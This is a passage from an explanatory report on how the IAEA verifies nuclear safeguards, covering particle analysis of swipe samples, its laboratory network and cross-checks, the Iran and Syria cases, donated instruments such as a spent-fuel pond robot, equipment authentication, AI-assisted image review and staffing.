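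The newer method, large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometry (LG-SIMS), needs no reactor. Analysts spread the dust on a small disc and sweep a beam of charged atoms across it. The beam knocks atoms out of the particles, and a large magnet sorts the charged ones by mass. The magnet's size matters because a smaller instrument can confuse uranium with combinations of other atoms that weigh almost the same. An atom of lead-208 joined to one of aluminium-27, for example, is very close in mass to an atom of uranium-235.

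The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run one of these instruments in Karlsruhe since 2013. Its *Environmental sample analysis* describes how a first scan picks out the uranium particles among millions of others and estimates their enrichment. The analysts then aim a fine beam at the particles of interest and measure all the uranium isotopes at once. Both steps together can take less than 24 hours.

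### What a single particle can and cannot reveal

Enrichment is the most useful property to measure in a particle. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to no more than 5%, a particle at 20% needs an explanation. Venchiarutti and colleagues note that the particles on a swipe often cover the full range of uranium that a plant has processed, so an operator who briefly made uranium at another enrichment may leave a trace of it.

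Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so a particle that contains much of it probably includes uranium that has been in a reactor. A particle's shape and chemical make-up may also show whether it came from ore, an industrial process or a piece of metal.

Analysts can't tell from a particle how much material there was, because a gram of uranium handled carelessly can shed as many particles as a tonne. They also can't tell how the particle got there. It may have formed in the room where inspectors found it, or arrived on second-hand equipment from another country. In the disputes described below over the particles found in Iran in 2003 and in Syria in 2008, the two sides argued mostly about how the particles had arrived, and much less about the laboratories' measurements.

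Knowing a particle's age would help with such questions. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230. When a plant purifies uranium it removes the thorium, which then starts to build up again. The time since purification is therefore roughly

age in years = thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms × 354,000.

If inspectors found 25-year-old highly enriched particles in a plant that opened ten years ago, the plant could not have made them.

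Uranium particles are difficult to date this way because they contain very little thorium. A 4-picogram particle of 90% enriched uranium contains about 100 million atoms of uranium-234, if this isotope makes up 1% of the total. After 20 years, around 6,000 of them have turned into thorium-230. A natural uranium particle of the same size would have only about 30 thorium-230 atoms. A mass spectrometer detects only a small fraction of the atoms in a particle. Any thorium left over from imperfect purification also makes the particle look older than it is. In 2025 the IAEA reported that its own laboratory and others in the network were still developing the technique for uranium particles.

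### Who belongs to the network

The IAEA's Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) consists of its own laboratories at Seibersdorf and the outside laboratories it has qualified to analyse its samples. In mid-2025 the network included 26 outside laboratories, in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and at the European Commission.

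All five nuclear-weapon states are on this list, and together they own close to half of the laboratories. The United States has seven, according to *Network of Analytical Laboratories*, a page from the Savannah River National Laboratory. Six belong to the US Department of Energy, which is also responsible for building the country's nuclear warheads, and one belongs to the armed forces. Britain has two, according to *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, a report by the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory. China, France and Russia have at least one each, which brings the total to at least twelve.

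Several of these laboratories are part of a weapons complex. Britain analyses its swipe samples at AWE Aldermaston, where it designs and makes its warheads. The American members include Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. The French swipe laboratory belongs to the military division of the country's atomic energy commission. Weapons programmes learned to analyse tiny particles decades ago to study fallout from their own tests and those of their rivals, so the IAEA would lose some of the world's most experienced analysts if it refused their help.

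Exceptions include the University of Western Australia, a member since 2012. Microscopy Australia, the research network its laboratory belongs to, describes the laboratory as the only university-based one qualified to analyse environmental samples for the IAEA.

The IAEA qualifies each of the 26 laboratories for particular kinds of work, and not all of them analyse swipes. Other work includes analysing nuclear material and heavy water and producing reference materials. Savannah River, for example, analyses uranium and plutonium from declared stocks and makes reference particles. In 2017 the IAEA counted 18 outside laboratories that could analyse swipes.

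To qualify, a laboratory needs suitable clean rooms and instruments and experienced staff, and it has to analyse test samples well enough to satisfy the IAEA. This typically takes two to five years, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* by Balsley, Humphrey and Baude (2024), who work at the IAEA. They wrote that Seibersdorf had the capacity for at most 20% of the environmental samples, or 120 of the roughly 600 a year. The Karlsruhe laboratory analyses about 100 a year.

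The IAEA could not do this work alone. If the United States withdrew its laboratories, which the Statute allows, 19 outside members would remain. The IAEA could still analyse the most sensitive samples at Seibersdorf, but it would have to wait longer for results from the rest or collect fewer samples.

### How the IAEA checks the laboratories

A national laboratory might get a result wrong through carelessness, through contamination or because its government wants a particular answer. The IAEA's first check against all three is the blind control sample. Staff at Seibersdorf include samples with known contents among the real ones, labelled with the same kind of code. The IAEA can then tell if a laboratory reports particles that aren't there or misses ones that are. A dishonest laboratory would also have trouble knowing which results to falsify, unless the uranium is unusual enough to identify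 the country.

The quality of a control sample depends on the particles on it, which are hard to make. Venchiarutti and colleagues describe a joint project by the IAEA, the Joint Research Centre's laboratory in Geel, Belgium, and a German research centre in Jülich. The Jülich team sprayed a uranium solution as droplets of equal size and heated them to 500°C, which left solid spheres of uranium oxide a little over a thousandth of a millimetre wide. They put about 15,000 of these on each carbon disc.

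The laboratories in Geel and Seibersdorf then measured the uranium in the particles without telling each other their results. In Geel, analysts used a microscope and fine glass needles to lift ten particles at a time onto a filament, and added a spike of uranium-233 for isotope dilution. The two laboratories' results agreed within their uncertainties. The particles later served in a proficiency test, in which laboratories analyse the same material and the organisers compare the results. The IAEA regularly runs such tests for the main techniques, and laboratories outside the network also take part.

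These tests measure how well a laboratory usually performs. To check a particular result, the IAEA can send swipes from the same place to laboratories in different countries. It can pair laboratories whose governments would prefer different answers, such as an American and a Russian one, so that a result both agree on is hard to dismiss as political. UKNNL attributes these cross-checks to the risk of contamination, which easily causes false results in such sensitive instruments.

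Disagreement is harder to interpret, because highly enriched particles may be rare. Suppose five of them are scattered through the dust from one room, and two laboratories each examine a different tenth of that dust. Each laboratory has about a 41% chance of finding at least one. Roughly half the time, exactly one of the two would report highly enriched uranium, even if neither made a mistake. So if a second laboratory finds no such particles, that is only weak evidence that the first was wrong.

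The IAEA can also examine disputed samples itself. It began using its own LG-SIMS instrument at Seibersdorf in 2011 and no longer has to take a government's word for what is on a swipe. Few results are contested, so even a fairly small laboratory can resolve the disputes. Its staff must analyse particles all the time, however, because they would soon be out of practice if they used the instrument only for disputes.

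### When two laboratories make the same mistake

A second laboratory's result is a better check when the two laboratories make errors for separate reasons. Suppose each gets 2% of its samples wrong. If the errors are independent, both laboratories will be wrong on 0.04% of the samples (0.02 × 0.02), or about one sample every four years at 600 samples a year.

Now suppose that half of each laboratory's errors have a common cause, which makes both laboratories wrong on the same 1% of samples. Each still has an error rate of 2%, so neither would do worse in a proficiency test. But both are now wrong on at least 1% of samples, or about six a year, 25 times as often as before. These errors are also harder to notice, because a common cause tends to produce the same wrong answer at both laboratories, whereas independent errors usually produce different ones. Adding a third laboratory doesn't help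 if the same cause affects it too.

Several things could plausibly mislead many laboratories at once. If an inspector brings in dust from another plant, or the sampling kit is dirty, every laboratory will correctly find particles that have nothing to do with the site. A faulty reference particle could also cause errors at many laboratories, and SRNL says that only three programmes in the world have the IAEA's approval to make reference particles. Many of the LG-SIMS instruments also come from a single manufacturer.

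Each cause needs a different remedy. Analysing an unused cloth from the same kit can reveal that the kit was contaminated. Combining fission-track analysis with LG-SIMS protects against the weaknesses of either method. The best check for dust on a sleeve is to take new swipes, but inspectors can do this only if the state lets them return.

### Enriched particles in Iran

In early 2003 Iran showed the IAEA a large enrichment site it was building at Natanz. Iran said it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help and had never tested them with nuclear material. Inspectors took swipe samples from the pilot plant before any uranium had entered it, and the laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in them.

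Iran replied that the particles must have come in on centrifuge parts it had bought abroad through middlemen. The explanation was plausible, but it contradicted Iran's earlier account of a purely domestic programme. Inspectors also wanted to take swipes at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran refused for months. When it agreed in August 2003, the inspectors noticed extensive renovations to the building. The swipes still picked up both low-enriched and highly enriched particles. That October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002.

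The IAEA questioned whether imported parts explained the rest. In February 2004 its Director General pointed out that parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. If all the uranium on the Iranian parts had rubbed off the imported ones, the contamination on the two should have been more alike. One room at Kalaye was also contaminated mainly with uranium enriched to 36%, but the imported parts had only negligible traces of it.

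To test Iran's explanation, the IAEA needed swipes from the place the parts had come from. The main suspect was the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Pakistan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not let inspectors into its enrichment plants, but in May 2005 it sent old centrifuge components to Vienna. The IAEA took swipes from them and compared the particles with those from Iran. In August 2005, The Washington Post reported that scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia had spent months reviewing the data.

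In September 2005 the Director General reported that the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium was of foreign origin. The IAEA could not yet account for all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched particles. In early 2008 it considered a related question, about uranium on equipment at an Iranian university, no longer outstanding.

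The laboratories did well in this case. Their results exposed two false statements by Iran, about foreign help and about testing with uranium, and later supported its denial of the most serious suspicion, that it had secretly made highly enriched uranium. It is reassuring that American scientists took part in a review with this outcome, because their government was accusing Iran of seeking a bomb at the time. But the IAEA took more than two years to settle the main question, and could do so only because Pakistan chose to cooperate. If laboratories had been able to date the particles reliably, they might have shown much sooner which ones were older than Iran's centrifuge programme.

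A dispute in 2023 ended faster. On 22 January inspectors took swipes at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, where Iran had declared it was enriching uranium to 60%. Within about five weeks the IAEA reported particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, close to weapons grade. Iran said the enrichment level had fluctuated unintentionally while operators adjusted the plant. By the end of May the IAEA had judged the evidence "not inconsistent" with this explanation and had no further questions. It chose this careful wording because inspectors could tell from the particles that the higher enrichment had occurred, but not whether anyone had intended it.

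Inspectors currently cannot collect such evidence in Iran. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all field verification there in February.

### Natural uranium in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The following year, American officials said it had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Syria said it had been a non-nuclear military building, and levelled the ruins. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Swipes from that visit carried a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium.

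Syria objected that the uranium must have come from the Israeli bombs. Laboratories could test this because the uranium used in some munitions is normally depleted uranium metal. The IAEA replied in 2009 that the isotopes, chemical composition and particle shapes were all inconsistent with munitions, and that there was only a low probability that the bombs had introduced the uranium. Syria did not change its account, and it refused to let the inspectors return to the site.

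The particles alone did not prove there had been a reactor, since natural uranium could have come from many other activities. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, based on the layout of the building and its cooling system as well as the uranium. The Board then found Syria in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but very little happened for the next 13 years.

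In 2024, shortly before Bashar al-Assad's government fell, inspectors took new swipes at three sites linked to the destroyed building. One site had many particles of processed natural uranium, and Arms Control Today (2025) reports that some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. Assad's successors could not explain the particles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Finds Uranium Traces in Syria Linked to Site Bombed by Israel*, but they let the inspectors return for more samples.

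In July 2026 Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA that it had found a site with nuclear material. American officials told Axios that the material was yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). When inspectors visited, they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Around 55 tonnes of this was stored as fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The difference between powder and finished fuel is important, and inspectors had to visit the site to establish which it was.

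Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The IAEA confirmed its earlier view that Syria had been building a gas-cooled reactor that used graphite to slow the neutrons, a type that can run on natural uranium. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that one of the three related sites had been for making fuel or preparing uranium for fuel, and that Syria had planned to use another for reprocessing.

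On 9 September 2026 the Board declared by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance (Al-Monitor, 2026). The origin of the uranium is still unresolved, and Britain's statement to the Board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), asked for further updates on it. When the IAEA wrote its report, it was still waiting for the results of swipes from two other places that inspectors had visited in August.

The laboratories had therefore been right about the uranium in 2008. Syria's explanation was weak from the start, but better instruments would not have made Assad's government accept that. The matter ended when a different government opened the sites, 18 years after the first swipes. Until then, the IAEA could say that Syria's explanation did not fit the particles, but it did not find the 73 tonnes of uranium.

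### More swipes than the laboratories can handle

The number of environmental samples doubled in about a decade, from roughly 300 to 600 a year, while the laboratory network barely grew. Balsley and colleagues reported in 2024 that the IAEA needed a month longer on average to process a sample than in 2019, mainly because the outside laboratories were full. The shortage of laboratory capacity also limits cross-checking. For two laboratories to do particle analysis on each of the 600 samples, the IAEA would need twelve instruments as fast as the one in Karlsruhe.

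In January 2026 the IAEA listed eight sample-analysis abilities for which it needed outside support, and placed three of them among the safeguards department's 17 top priorities. One is dating uranium and plutonium in environmental samples. Another is ensuring the quality of the network's analyses, especially of particles, with suitable control methods and certified reference materials. The third is capacity. The IAEA wants to replace critical instruments in time, get more analyses from existing members and qualify new laboratories.

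The other five are less urgent but would also have helped in past disputes. The IAEA wants faster results for high-priority samples and better ways to recognise man-made particles from their shape and chemical elements. It used this kind of evidence against Syria's claim about munitions. It also wants to analyse particles that contain both uranium and plutonium, improve its databases of past samples and industrial processes, and manage laboratory results more reliably.

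The IAEA is asking for most of this from the governments that already run the network. Money alone would not solve the problem quickly, because a new laboratory takes years to qualify. One that applied in January 2026 would probably start work on real samples between 2028 and 2031.

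## Getting instruments from member states and making sure they can be trusted

Inspectors also need equipment that works inside the plants, such as radiation detectors, cameras and seals. Companies have little reason to develop it unprompted, because the IAEA and a few national and regional inspectorates are almost the only customers. In 2008 the IAEA acknowledged that it could not afford to develop instruments on its own, so it depends on member states' support programmes for most new ones.

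### The support programmes and what they give

The United States set up the first support programme in 1977 and manages it with Brookhaven National Laboratory. There were 21 programmes in 2008 and there are now 24, according to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*. China and Russia each run one. The IAEA reported that the programmes worked on 281 tasks in 28 technical areas in the year to June 2025. A task may require a donor to design a new detector or only to let inspectors practise in a plant.

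The United States gives the widest range of help. Its national laboratories can design an instrument, build it, test it and look for ways to defeat it, so the American programme can deliver finished equipment as well as people and laboratory services.

Britain has run a programme to support the IAEA since 1981. Between April 2021 and March 2024 it gave over £5 million, in money and in kind, to more than 35 tasks, according to UKNNL, or roughly £140,000 per task. Britain mostly provided knowledge and access rather than new hardware. This included courses at its nuclear sites, analyses in its two network laboratories, and two centres that collect published information about other countries' nuclear industries. British specialists also helped the IAEA make better use of past data when it evaluates material balances.

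Norway, which set up the 24th programme, has no nuclear power plants and has shut its four research reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Norway will help train inspectors, develop and test ways to measure spent fuel, and work on safeguards by design, which means planning for inspections before construction. Even a small donor can help with design, because early advice can prevent expensive mistakes such as the sheaths that the operator had to cut away at Rokkasho.

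### Deciding what to ask for

The safeguards department begins by asking its own divisions, from working-level staff to directors, which abilities they need. Section heads and directors then rank the answers by five criteria:

- effectiveness, or how much the ability would help the department meet its technical objectives and detect signs of a weapons programme;
- efficiency, meaning savings in time, cost and effort;
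- effort against impact, or whether the benefits justify the cost and how widely the department would feel them;
- challenge and risk, including what could happen if the department never gets the ability;
- urgency.

The department's senior leaders review the result. In its January 2026 priorities document, the IAEA lists 82 abilities for which it expects to need outside support and marks 17 of them as top priorities. It publishes the criteria but not the scores, so a donor can't tell how close the other 65 came to being top priorities.

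Only three of the 17 are about field instruments. The IAEA wants to track transport casks without an inspector present, check spent fuel more efficiently, and improve its surveillance cameras. Five others concern software, data and the staff's ability to use them. The rest include the three laboratory needs described earlier and safeguards for small reactors, enrichment plants and nuclear-powered ships. This mix matches the department's spending, since information technology has overtaken inspection equipment as its largest expense after staff.

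The IAEA describes the result it wants and leaves the method open. For example, it wants to be able to detect in real time whether a plant declared to produce only low-enriched uranium is producing highly enriched uranium. A donor could propose a detector on the pipes, a faster way to analyse samples, or something the IAEA has not thought of.

Every two years the department also publishes a development programme, which breaks these broad needs into specific work. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022) contains 26 plans, each with a named manager, on subjects such as seals, surveillance and unattended measurement. The plans cover all the department's development work, whoever pays for it, so that donors can avoid duplicating it.

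For each piece of work that needs a donor, a staff member writes a task proposal, and a coordination team in Vienna sends it to the support programmes, which are free to refuse. Britain, for instance, compares each proposal with its own capabilities and priorities before it answers. If a programme accepts, the IAEA appoints a task officer and the donor names a contact. The two agree on a plan, write progress reports and hold review meetings. At the end, the task officer reports what the task achieved and how the department is using the results.

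### Testing and authorisation

The IAEA has no reactor, fuel pond or enrichment plant of its own, so it has to test prototypes in its members' plants. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA checks that equipment from the support programmes meets its specification, works reliably, survives transport and suits the inspectors who will use it. Equipment that does well moves through several stages of development until it gets authorisation, the formal approval for use in inspections.

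A detector that works well for the physicist who invented it can still be useless to an inspector who has to carry it through an airport, set it up while wearing gloves, and decontaminate it before taking it home. The IAEA also needs manuals, spare parts, training, and software that works with its other systems.

Once equipment is authorised, the IAEA has to keep it running. In the year to June 2025, its cameras, detectors, unattended systems and electronic seals failed in fewer than one in a thousand uses. The IAEA attributes this low failure rate to backup systems, modular designs and preventive maintenance.

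### A robot for spent-fuel ponds

Operators keep spent reactor fuel under water for years to cool, and inspectors have to confirm that it is all still there. Two typical assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) from a large power reactor contain about one significant quantity of plutonium.

Inspectors can check the fuel by its glow. Gamma rays from the fuel knock electrons loose in the water. Light travels through water at about three quarters of its speed in a vacuum, and an electron that moves faster than this gives off blue and ultraviolet light, called Cherenkov light. An electron needs about 0.26 million electronvolts of energy to move that fast. Caesium-137, a major source of radiation in old fuel, emits gamma rays of 0.66 million electronvolts, so even fuel that has cooled for decades glows faintly.

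For years inspectors have stood on a gantry above the pond and looked through a hand-held viewer at one assembly after another. According to the IAEA, a pond can hold hundreds of assemblies and the heat can reach 40°C. The light shines mostly straight up between the rods, so inspectors have to hold the viewer directly above each assembly.

A hand-held viewer can expose a missing assembly or a dummy that gives off no radiation. It is much harder to detect a partial defect, such as an assembly in which someone has replaced half the rods. To find one, inspectors have to measure the assembly's brightness and compare it with what they would expect from its age and the energy it produced in the reactor.

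Canada and Sweden had already supported work on a digital viewer, and Chen, Gerwing and colleagues tested a prototype in Sweden (*Development of a High Sensitivity Digital Cerenkov Viewing Device Prototype*, 2002). Inspectors used the viewer mainly for old or lightly used fuel, whose light is faint. But they did not use it often, because it was bulky and suited only some situations, according to *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Experience Verifying Spent Fuel* (Orton, Parise and colleagues, 2017). The IAEA still needed a smaller instrument and a way to hold it steady above every assembly.

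In 2017 the IAEA launched a public competition for inspection robots. It received more than 300 entries and invited 12 teams to demonstrate prototypes at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. *Exploring the Future of Robotic Applications for IAEA Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, Finker and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why floating robots did best: they needed less new technology than the alternatives, a suitable viewer was available, and checking spent fuel took up a lot of inspectors' time. Three designs then went to the Loviisa power plant in Finland for trials in a real pond, according to World Nuclear News' *Robot developed to assist verification of used fuel*. In 2019 the IAEA chose a design from Datastart, a Hungarian company.

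The resulting Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device is a small floating platform that carries a new digital viewer. It crosses the pond by itself, using CSIRO software to map the pond and track its position. Along the way, it records the position and light of each assembly. It can also get under covers that block an inspector's view from the gantry.

CSIRO's *Australian tech helping safeguard international nuclear material* (January 2023) announced a successful test of a robot at a nuclear plant in South America. By summer 2023 the IAEA had tested the robot in two states and validated it in a third for detecting partial defects. The IAEA reported that a year later it had used the robot at three facilities in two states. The Swedish and Finnish programmes supported tests at several facilities, and in the year to June 2025 the IAEA authorised the robot for partial-defect checks. Meanwhile, Australia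 developed computer-vision software to help the robot work with less supervision.

The process took about eight years. Hungary, Australia, Finland and Sweden, which have no nuclear weapons, could contribute because the robot required no knowledge of weapons. Sokolov and colleagues describe the robot as the first robotic system the IAEA regularly uses in inspections.

Work remains after authorisation, and in January 2026 the IAEA again listed partial-defect checks with the "next generation device" among its 17 top priorities. The method also relies on the operator's records for the fuel's age and energy output, a weakness the robot can't remove. An operator who had replaced some rods could claim that the assembly was dimmer because it had produced less energy. But the operator would also have to falsify the reactor's operating history, which inspectors check separately.

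### A finished instrument from one donor

The United States gave the IAEA a system that checks cylinders of uranium hexafluoride at enrichment plants without an inspector present. It measures the enrichment and the mass of uranium-235 in each cylinder.

Detectors outside a cylinder can use two kinds of radiation for this. Uranium absorbs most of its own gamma rays, so those that escape come from a thin outer layer. Neutrons, which form when radiation from uranium-234 strikes fluorine, escape from the whole cylinder. To find the mass of uranium-235, analysts also need the weight of the contents:

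mass of uranium-235 = mass of uranium hexafluoride × 0.676 × enrichment.

The factor 0.676 is uranium's share of the compound's weight. A cylinder with 2,200 kg of hexafluoride enriched to 5% contains about 74 kg of uranium-235. A hand-held detector with an uncertainty of 7% would leave this figure uncertain by about 5 kg. An unattended system can measure every cylinder that passes, for longer and in the same position each time.

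The IAEA could choose among hundreds of ideas for the pond robot, and the finished device combines work from several countries. For the cylinder system, it relied on one donor that had the laboratories to do the whole job. Using one donor saves the IAEA a lot of coordination but leaves it dependent on that donor for detailed knowledge of the design. A plant's government may also be wary of an American-made instrument that records everything the plant ships. In its 2025 report, the IAEA recorded that the system had been transferred but did not record any authorisation.

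### Trusting equipment in someone else's plant

A camera in a fuel store may run for months without an inspector in the building. The people around it work for the operator it monitors, and the camera may come from the operator's country. The IAEA therefore has to consider that someone might alter the equipment, change the data on the way to Vienna, or show the camera a false scene.

Authentication means confirming that equipment and data are genuine. Inspectors can compare an instrument's software with the version that specialists have reviewed, and test a detector with a radioactive source they brought themselves. If a state supplies several identical units, the IAEA can choose at random which to install and which to take apart. Suppose a state delivers ten cameras and has tampered with two. If specialists dismantle three, they have a 53% chance of picking at least one altered camera. If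 the state has tampered with five, the chance is 92%. Since the state doesn't know which cameras will end up in the plant, it would have to alter many to be confident of success, and would then probably get caught.

Seals and tamper-indicating cases make it difficult to open a cabinet and close it again without leaving a trace, but they don't keep anyone out. The IAEA used to send its standard metal seals back to Vienna for checking, but it is replacing them with a type that inspectors can verify on the spot. Cables need protection too, and in 2025 the IAEA was testing a time-domain reflectometry system, which sends a pulse down a cable and times any echo from a break or splice. A pulse travels about 20 cm per nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds comes from a disturbance about 10 m along the cable.

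A camera can protect its pictures by signing them digitally. It uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a signature from the contents of each picture. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one. If someone alters even one pixel, the signature no longer matches the picture. As long as the private key never leaves the camera, the IAEA and the host state can both confirm that a picture is genuine, and neither can forge one. If both sides held the same secret key, each could forge pictures and blame the other. But a signature doesn't prove that the scene in front of the lens was real, so the IAEA may also need a second camera or a radiation detector.

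An independent vulnerability review tests how well these measures work together. Specialists who did not design the instrument try to defeat it before the IAEA relies on it. Ideally, they come from a different country than the instrument's makers, who might overlook a weakness or have put it there deliberately. Many people with these skills work in national laboratories, so the IAEA often has to borrow the reviewers as well. A review also goes out of date as attackers get better tools. In January 2026, the IAEA asked for help with quickly detecting breaches of its unattended systems and assessing threats from new technology.

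The IAEA shares some equipment with national or regional authorities, which saves money and means fewer cameras for the operator to accommodate. In the year to June 2025, these authorities supplied cameras, installation hardware and software for analysing the data. The basic rule for joint use is that the IAEA must be able to reach its own conclusion. It needs its own copy of the data straight from the instrument and its own way of verifying them, and its partner must not be able to open the equipment or change the settings without the IAEA.

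Shared software needs as much care as shared cameras. The IAEA developed one of its main review programs with the European Commission, which runs its own inspectorate in the European Union. If the program failed to detect an event, both inspectorates could miss it.

These protections also depend on the equipment staying in place. In June 2022 Iran had 27 IAEA cameras removed from its nuclear sites, so those cameras could no longer record images there for the agency to authenticate.

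### Gaps, upkeep and single suppliers

Donors tend to give what they already have or want to develop. The IAEA accepts this and labels the items on its priorities list with keywords such as "spent fuel verification" and "training", so that donors can find subjects that interest them. It also doesn't ask for annual commitments. This approach makes it easier to attract donors but harder to direct their support to the most urgent needs.

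In 2024, the IAEA's laboratory network most needed more capacity to analyse swipes, but no laboratory was in the process of qualifying for that work, and a backlog remained. Governments may have found swipe analysis too difficult or expensive rather than uninteresting. Laboratories in Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands were trying to qualify to analyse nuclear material, and one in Argentina to analyse heavy water. Two American laboratories had just qualified to supply reference materials.

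Donated instruments can also be expensive to maintain. Developing a prototype is an attractive project for a national laboratory, but few donors are eager to pay for batteries, software updates and repairs ten years later. By mid-2025 the safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment in use, which had cost it more than €259 million. If they lasted ten years on average, replacing them would cost about €26 million a year at the original prices. The IAEA warned in 2023 that from the late 2020s its replacement costs would be significantly higher than past contributions, partly because of inflation. In 2025 it still expected a shortfall.

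The department now requires an estimate of whole-life costs before it releases money from its fund for managing equipment. This should help it turn down gifts that it could not afford to maintain. The IAEA also has to start looking for a replacement well before a manufacturer stops making parts, because a new instrument takes years to introduce. By mid-2023 it had authorised a new electronic seal because the old one was becoming obsolete, but two years later the new seal was in use at only eight facilities in four states.

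Reliance on one supplier is harder to avoid because a single design has advantages. The IAEA has almost finished moving its surveillance to one family of camera modules, which simplifies training and spare parts. But a hidden flaw could affect cameras worldwide, and the IAEA would be in difficulty if production stopped. The pond robot has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it uses one company's hardware and one agency's navigation software.

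The IAEA chose the manufacturer of its next hand-held gamma detector by competition, while the German support programme developed the software. Separating hardware from software in this way makes it easier to replace the manufacturer without starting again. The IAEA can also keep spare units and insist on access to designs and source code, but it still needs engineers who understand the equipment well enough to use the designs and code.

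### Using AI to review what the instruments record

Cameras produce far more pictures than inspectors can examine. If each of the IAEA's nearly 1,400 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would take about 74 million a year. The IAEA has started using deep learning, a form of AI that learns from examples, to find the pictures inspectors need to examine. By mid-2025 it had authorised this software at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, and it reported that inspectors spent substantially less time on reviews.

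It makes sense to approve the software one facility at a time, because a program that recognises a fuel cask in one building may miss it in another with different lighting. A false alarm only wastes an inspector's time, but nobody may look at a picture that the software wrongly discards. The IAEA could test for such errors by adding pictures of staged movements, much as it tests laboratories with control samples. With support from the European Commission, the agency also plans to add a second object-detection method to its own, which would help most if the two methods made different mistakes.

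The department also has a chatbot for administrative work, which runs offline on the department's own computers to protect confidential information. In January 2026 the IAEA made AI one of its six strategic initiatives for safeguards. It wants to find more uses for AI and set rules for them, and its top priorities include better analysis tools and training staff to use AI. A related project will combine data from separate systems on one secure platform.

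Most of this will need outside help, which is harder to arrange than it is for a radiation detector. A donor can develop a detector using its own uranium, but an AI system for safeguards needs safeguards data, which the IAEA has promised states it will keep confidential. Outside developers will probably have to work in Vienna or train their systems on substitute data.

### Looking for steadier and private donors

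Another of the six initiatives is meant to make support more predictable. The IAEA wants some governments to become "sustaining" donors that commit to supporting a particular area, such as laboratories or training, over a longer period. This would suit maintenance much better than separate tasks, although a government could presumably still withdraw when its budget or policy changed.

The IAEA also has partnership agreements with four non-governmental bodies, including VERTIC, a British research group on treaty verification, and the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Russia. It is considering a fund through which companies could give money, services or equipment for innovation projects. It also planned an evening for companies to present their technology at the November 2026 safeguards symposium, according to Madden.

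Companies could be especially useful in robotics and AI, where much of the expertise is commercial, but they also bring conflicts of interest. A nuclear company might donate to the inspectorate that checks its plants, and a software company might give away a product in the hope of selling years of updates. A common fund would help the IAEA manage these conflicts if its own staff chose the projects and suppliers, but much less if each company could decide what its gift was for.

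## Hiring, borrowing and training staff

The IAEA needs people who understand reactors, enrichment plants and mass spectrometers. It recruits most of them mid-career, after national laboratories, power companies and regulators have trained them. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), only 78 of the agency's 1,136 regular professional staff held posts in the two lowest professional grades in June 2025. The IAEA therefore depends on national nuclear industries for its own employees as well as for the specialists it borrows.

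There are six main ways to come and work in Vienna:

| Route | Who pays | Who selects | Whom the person answers to | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular staff | The IAEA | The IAEA, by open competition | The Director General | Usually a job elsewhere after about seven years |
| Cost-free experts | A member state | The IAEA, from the donor's candidates | The Director General, with progress reports to the donor | Usually home after two to five years |
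| Junior professional officers, who are early-career specialists | A member state | The IAEA, from the donor's candidates | The Director General, with progress reports to the donor | Home after about two years, or another IAEA post |
| Consultants | The IAEA or a donor | The IAEA | The IAEA, under a contract for a set task | Another contract or job |
| Trainees | The IAEA, with donors' help | The IAEA, from governments' nominees | The Director General | Usually a nuclear job at home |
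| TechTrack recruits, in junior technical posts | Donors | The IAEA | The Director General | Free to compete for other IAEA posts |

### Regular staff

A professional usually starts on a three-year contract. The IAEA can extend it, but under its rotation policy most professionals leave after about seven years. It keeps some people longer if their skills are hard to replace. Rotation brings in people with recent industry experience and gives more countries a turn at the posts. But someone who has spent years learning how one country's plants work may have to leave just when that knowledge is most useful. In June 2025, 83 regular professionals were on their final contract and another 277 were due to reach retirement age within seven years, together nearly a third of the total.

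The IAEA gets an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy, but budget constraints have delayed recruitment and left more posts empty. In June 2025, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. Over those two years, 249 staff left and the IAEA made only 175 appointments.

Pay is a problem mainly for skills that are also in demand outside the nuclear industry. In June 2026 the IAEA advertised for someone to lead the team that coordinates the support programmes and manages the recruitment of cost-free experts. The advertisement, *Team Leader (SG-Support Programmes)(P4)*, offered a three-year contract at about $116,000 a year tax-free, including the adjustment for living in Vienna. That is a good salary for a nuclear specialist from most countries, but an experienced AI engineer could earn far more at a technology company. In January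 2026 the IAEA asked donors to help it attract recruits from sectors such as technology.

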